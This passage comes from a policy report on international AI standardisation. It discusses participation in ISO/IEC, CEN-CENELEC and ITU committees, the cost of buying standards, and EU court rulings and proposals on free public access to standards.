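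The best evidence on whether membership affects the content of standards is ISO/IEC's definition of risk, which the EU found unsuitable for the AI Act because it concerns an organisation's objectives. An expert active in both committees told the Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. Broader membership might have exposed the problem sooner, but people may have noticed it only because of the law.

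The same expert described a "big push" from the United States and large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. The Observatory says the dispute delayed the European work by more than a year, which supports the suspicion that trying to reuse international work slowed JTC 21. The push failed, and JTC 21 wrote its own standard. Corporate influence could delay the result but not determine it once a public authority, the Commission, had to approve it. No equivalent authority checks SC 42's standards against a law.

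### ITU and China's role

Governments have more control at ITU than in ISO and IEC, but companies and research institutes can submit proposals too, and Chinese organisations have used this route well. In July 2026, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology was leading work to turn ITU's Recommendation on benchmarking foundation models into a testing system, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker's (2026) report from ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Chinese experts also led a new ITU group on embodied AI, such as robots.

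Whoever writes a benchmark influences what counts as a safe or capable model. China's position also reflects other countries' lack of interest. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer knew what ITU was, while his Chinese colleagues had planned and organised. Other members can object to a draft before ITU approves it, but only if they have someone reading the drafts.

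In November 2026 China said it had led 78 international AI standards. "Leading" a standard usually means a country's experts proposed the project or edited the text. It doesn't mean the country wrote every clause or controlled the vote, and a standard with editors from two countries can appear in both countries' totals. The figure is a sign of sustained effort, but a short vocabulary standard counts as much as a demanding test method.

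At the summit, ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, also launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, senior UN figures and managers from technology companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and China's ZTE, but nobody from civil society or academia. An open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear about harm.

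The new commission's job is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It cannot make rules, so its membership is evidence of whom ITU's leadership consults on broad priorities, not of who approves Recommendations. Civil society groups did take part in the summit.

### Human rights and the case for wider participation

The UN human rights office argued for wider participation in technical standard-setting for new digital technologies in a 2023 report to the Human Rights Council. Standards can affect rights such as privacy and freedom of expression, even when engineers treat the choices as technical. The office called for more human rights expertise in standards bodies and fewer barriers to civil society, including the cost of taking part and of buying standards documents.

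This argument is strongest where a standard sets how much harm is acceptable. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told the Observatory that a company could follow every step for detecting bias in its data and still cause harm. An engineer can judge whether a test for bias is reliable, but the people the system might reject for a job also have a stake in how much bias is allowed. The argument is weaker for standards on file formats or vocabulary, though even a definition can matter, as the dispute over "risk" showed.

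Defenders reply that companies hold much of the expertise and will have to apply the standards. The Commission made this argument to the Ombudsman. It is a persuasive reason for industry to take part, but it doesn't show how large industry's share should be, or why three or four companies should supply so many of the most active people.

Consensus rules offer some protection against control by any single bloc, because sustained opposition from an important interest can hold up a text, and rival companies and governments rarely want the same thing. Agreement is the norm in SC 42. The *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 decisions and treats them as unanimous unless it notes otherwise. But agreement among those present is little evidence of the views of groups that could not afford to come, and the committee's leadership judges which objections count.

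Public money has helped in Europe. The Commission gives an average of about €4.2 million a year, for all subjects and not just AI, to four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They have no vote in JTC 21, but Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards, and ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. ETUC pointed out in December 2025 that anyone in a member country can also comment on a draft during the public enquiry. ISO and IEC offer training. Their joint committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, says ideas from SC 42's workshops have led to several new projects.

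The American standards agency NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have run pilot schemes that collect comments from a wider public and pass them to the committees. Some civil society experts told Roberts and Ziosi that anything short of full participation would give them little influence. Their concern is reasonable, because commenters can't respond when the drafters reject a suggestion.

Full participation can slow the work, however. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that newcomers reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed, or misunderstood the procedure. Such delays are a serious problem for frontier AI, where standards already arrive late. But faster procedures can limit participation. JTC 21 has put strict time limits on resolving comments, and an expert with five hours a week will find those harder to meet than a company with full-time staff.

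The conflict between inclusion and speed is partly a funding problem. The interviewees said debates were repeated mainly because people could not attend consistently, so new members kept arriving in the middle of a discussion. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, along with better training. A grant that keeps the same person on a project from start to finish would widen participation and avoid some of the repetition, whereas paying for a single trip could lead to more of it.

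## Who can read the standards, and who should pay for them?

People who cannot join a committee can still criticise its standards if they can read them. ITU publishes most of its Recommendations for free, so the complaint about paywalls concerns ISO, IEC and the national bodies that sell their texts. The joint AI Standards Exchange Database only links to standards, so readers still face the paywall.

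### What the standards cost

ISO's *Responsible AI governance and impact standards package* contains PDFs of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. It costs 365 Swiss francs after a 10 per cent discount. ISO's *AI and information security management package* combines ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, and costs 342 francs. Prices also depend on the seller. Intertek Inform's *NS-ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) lists the Norwegian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, 66 pages in English, at US$137.86 before tax.

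A small firm that wanted the standards on management, impact assessment and risk would therefore pay ISO 365 francs plus the price of ISO/IEC 23894. It would probably also need to buy ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that ISO/IEC 23894 builds on. ISO and IEC do offer the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, as a free download.

Other organisations give away more of their standards. ETSI, the third European standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC, lets anyone download its standards, including a 2025 specification of security requirements for AI systems. IEEE offers several of its AI ethics standards for free.

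A few hundred francs is a minor expense for a company about to pay an auditor, but it matters more to a charity, a journalist or a student who wants to compare several standards and will earn nothing from them.

### What the paywall prevents

ISO's website shows a standard's scope and definitions for free, but usually not its requirements. Anyone can therefore criticise the definition of risk that caused trouble in Europe, but someone who sees that an AI company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to pay to find out what the auditor was supposed to check.

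Free access to ISO/IEC 42001 would let outsiders judge whether the certificate is worth much in general, but not whether a particular company deserved it. The standard lets a company leave out controls if it justifies doing so, and the justification and the audit report normally stay private.

Academics can get access to the standards more easily, because their university library may already subscribe. But copyright limits how much of a standard they can reproduce, and many of their readers cannot look up the clause under discussion. This makes mistaken criticism harder to correct, which is a problem for both the standards bodies and their critics.

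The price is a larger obstacle in poorer countries, where a few hundred francs may be a substantial part of a month's salary. The UN human rights office listed the cost of documents among the barriers to civil society. At a hearing in March 2026, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum made a similar complaint about financial barriers in the European system, according to highlights published by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026). Neither complaint includes an estimate of how many people would use the standards if they were free. Taking part in committees also costs far more than reading the standards.

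### How the European courts opened up some standards

In October 2016, a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union first made it harder to defend charging people to read harmonised standards, although the case, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*, wasn't about access. A builder in Dublin had used crushed rock containing pyrite in a new youth centre, and its floors and ceilings cracked. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock. The EU court held that it could, because the Commission's role in requesting, supervising and citing harmonised standards makes them part of EU law.

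In 2018, two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, according to *Is it really all about the money*, an academic article on the case. The standards concerned toy safety and the release of nickel from consumer products. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

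The Court of Justice overturned both decisions in March 2024 (case C-588/21 P). EU institutions can withhold a document if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found that the rule of law created such an interest. Since harmonised standards have legal effects, people must be able to read them to know their rights and obligations and to check whether a product complies.

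The Court did not decide whether copyright protects these standards. According to Euronews (2024), CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment had not called their copyright into question, while the campaigners' lawyers expected "a full reset of the European Standardisation System".

The change in practice has been smaller than a reset. A European Commission decision (2025) describes an applicant who did not get a timely reply, applied again in July 2024 and learned in November that the standards were available online to anyone who logged in with an EU account. For one of these standards, an ISO text on environmental labels that CEN had adopted, the Commission held only the cover and foreword in English. The right of access covers documents that an institution has, so the public cannot get a text from the Commission if the standards bodies never send it. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium)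 says in its policy brief *Common Specifications* that copyright restrictions have kept standards from reaching the Commission.

### The lawsuit by ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC sued in the General Court on 6 December 2024 to stop the Commission from releasing international standards they own (case T-631/24). Their main argument, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), is that the 2024 judgment concerned only harmonised standards. They say the Commission should have consulted them and weighed the public interest again before releasing international ones.

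They also argue that the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation and disregarded the EU's obligations under world trade agreements. They further object to its decision to release the standards worldwide, including to people not subject to EU law. This last objection has some force, because the Court based its 2024 ruling on people's need to know the law that governs them, which is a weaker reason for giving a free copy to a company in California that sells nothing in Europe. But once a text is free to read in the EU, people elsewhere can in practice read it too, and checking who is entitled to see it would exclude some of the people the ruling was meant to help.

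The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet, but the Court of Justice has meanwhile decided another case relevant to the dispute.

### Free access to ISO's cigarette tests

In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the national product safety authority to check whether filter cigarettes met the EU's limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. An EU directive sets those limits and requires laboratories to measure emissions with ISO methods. The foundation objected that the methods don't account for smokers partly blocking the filter when they hold a cigarette. It also pointed out that the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal.

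A Dutch court accepted both points after a 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the authority and several tobacco companies appealed. The Court of Justice's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) summarises its ruling of 21 April 2026 (case C-155/24). Where an EU directive that protects health imposes ISO standards, people must have access to them that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must pay to create that access, particularly if intellectual property rights protect the standards.

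The foundation still lost on its main demand, a different way of measuring emissions. It had been able to read the standards during the case, so it could not base that demand on their absence from the Official Journal. Free access lets people see that a test is poor, but they still need a political or legal way to change it.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment as confirmation of the existing approach and noted that the Court had again not addressed whether copyright exists in the standards. That is correct, but it understates the change. The binding part of the ruling requires free access, and this time the requirement covers standards written by ISO (Official Journal of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026*, 2026). Clarke-Williams (2026) reported in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that ISO might have to open up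 many of its standards.

The judgment weakens ISO and IEC's claim in their lawsuit that international standards are a separate matter. The cases differ, however, because the tobacco directive makes the ISO methods compulsory, while following a harmonised standard is voluntary. But the judgment strengthens ISO and IEC's claim to compensation, because the Court said that the EU should bear the cost.

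### What the rulings mean for AI standards

Access depends on what the law does with a standard, and much less on who wrote it. The likely position in the EU is as follows:

| Use of the standard | AI example | Right to read it for free? |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislation itself requires people to use it | None under the AI Act | Yes, at the EU's expense |
| The Commission cites a European text as a harmonised standard | EN 18286, on quality management | Yes |
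| The Commission cites an ISO/IEC text as a harmonised standard | None so far for the AI Act | Probably, but ISO and IEC dispute it |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt an ISO/IEC text, but the Commission does not cite it | ISO/IEC 23894 | No |
| Companies buy it and get certified by choice | ISO/IEC 42001 | No |

The quality management standard that Europe wrote for the AI Act should therefore be free to read, while ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, remains on sale. The Court's reasoning covers only standards to which public authorities have given legal effect. It does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001 when a large customer requires a certificate from all its suppliers, even though such a contract can be as hard for a small supplier to avoid as a law.

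If citing an ISO/IEC text means making it free to read, the rulings could also give ISO and IEC a reason to withhold permission and Europe a reason to write its own version. More Europeans could then read the standards they need, but companies would have to follow different texts in different markets, which international standards exist to prevent.

American courts have reached a similar result through copyright law. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online for non-commercial purposes without permission once regulators had incorporated them into law. That decision doesn't apply to purely voluntary standards either.

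### Do sales pay for the work?

The standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for editing, meetings and committee secretariats. If sales cover part of these costs, companies that use the standards contribute and taxpayers pay less. This is a reasonable way to fund a document whose readers are mainly commercial.

The work depends less on sales than it may seem, though, since the Geneva offices get most of their income from national dues and the experts receive no share of the sales. Lost sales would hurt the national bodies more, because they have to pay those dues. If their income fell, they might cut support for their domestic committees. Free standards could therefore make participation more unequal, unless governments replaced the lost income.

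Nobody has shown how large the loss would be. In the American case, Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years, and the standards bodies suing it could not produce an economic analysis showing harm. Sales at one of those bodies had risen over the period, which counts against predictions of collapse, although they might have risen further without the free copies. AI standards also make up only a few dozen of the more than 25,000 in ISO's catalogue, though ISO/IEC 42001 probably earns more than most because every company seeking a certificate needs a copy.

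ETSI's largest source of income is its members' contributions, but this model raises concerns about corporate influence because companies are full members and can vote. Partly because of such concerns, the EU changed its rules in 2022 so that only national standards bodies could take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests.

### Read-only access

As a compromise between selling a standard and giving it away, a publisher can let anyone read the text on a screen but charge for a copy to download, print or share. CEN and CENELEC (2025) endorsed this "free readability" on condition that copyright remains. In 2020, ISO opened a set of standards useful in the pandemic, on subjects such as ventilators and protective clothing, in read-only form.

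Free read-only access to AI standards would meet most of the objections to the paywall. A journalist could check what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and a critic's readers could look up the disputed clause. Many sales would continue, because a company running a management system would still want a copy it could store and mark up. Some small firms would use only the free version, and publishers would lose the income from them.

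Poor software can undo much of the benefit of read-only access. The American judges noted that the standards bodies' online reading rooms did not allow searching or printing, and that the text blurred when readers enlarged it. These limits make it hard to compare two standards and may exclude people with poor eyesight. Read-only access should at least include search and screen-reader support, which standards bodies can provide without giving up copyright.

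### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

The European Commission wants to write the Court's rulings into the new standardisation regulation it proposed in October. Public repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness. That would be simpler than asking the Commission for each document, and readers should be less likely to find that only the cover is available.

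EUbusiness' account leaves open how much the repositories would cost and whether ISO and IEC would be paid for texts they own. These questions matter because the April judgment requires the EU to pay in some cases but doesn't set the amount. Adach lists the use of international standards in EU law among the problems that led to the revision, so the Commission knows of the difficulty.

The proposal also clarifies when the Commission can adopt "common specifications", its own technical requirements for cases where suitable standards are missing. The AI Act already allows these. They would be free to read, like other EU legislation, but Kommerskollegium warns that they could either leave out international standards and weaken global alignment, or copy them without compensation and provoke more lawsuits.

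Moledo del Río would go further and transfer the writing of harmonised standards from the private bodies to an accountable public body with balanced representation, like the US Access Board, which writes accessibility standards. The public would pay for this work, but the new body would have to recruit the experts whom companies now supply at their own expense. The Commission has kept the partnership with the private bodies. Its proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which can still change the rules on access before they become law.
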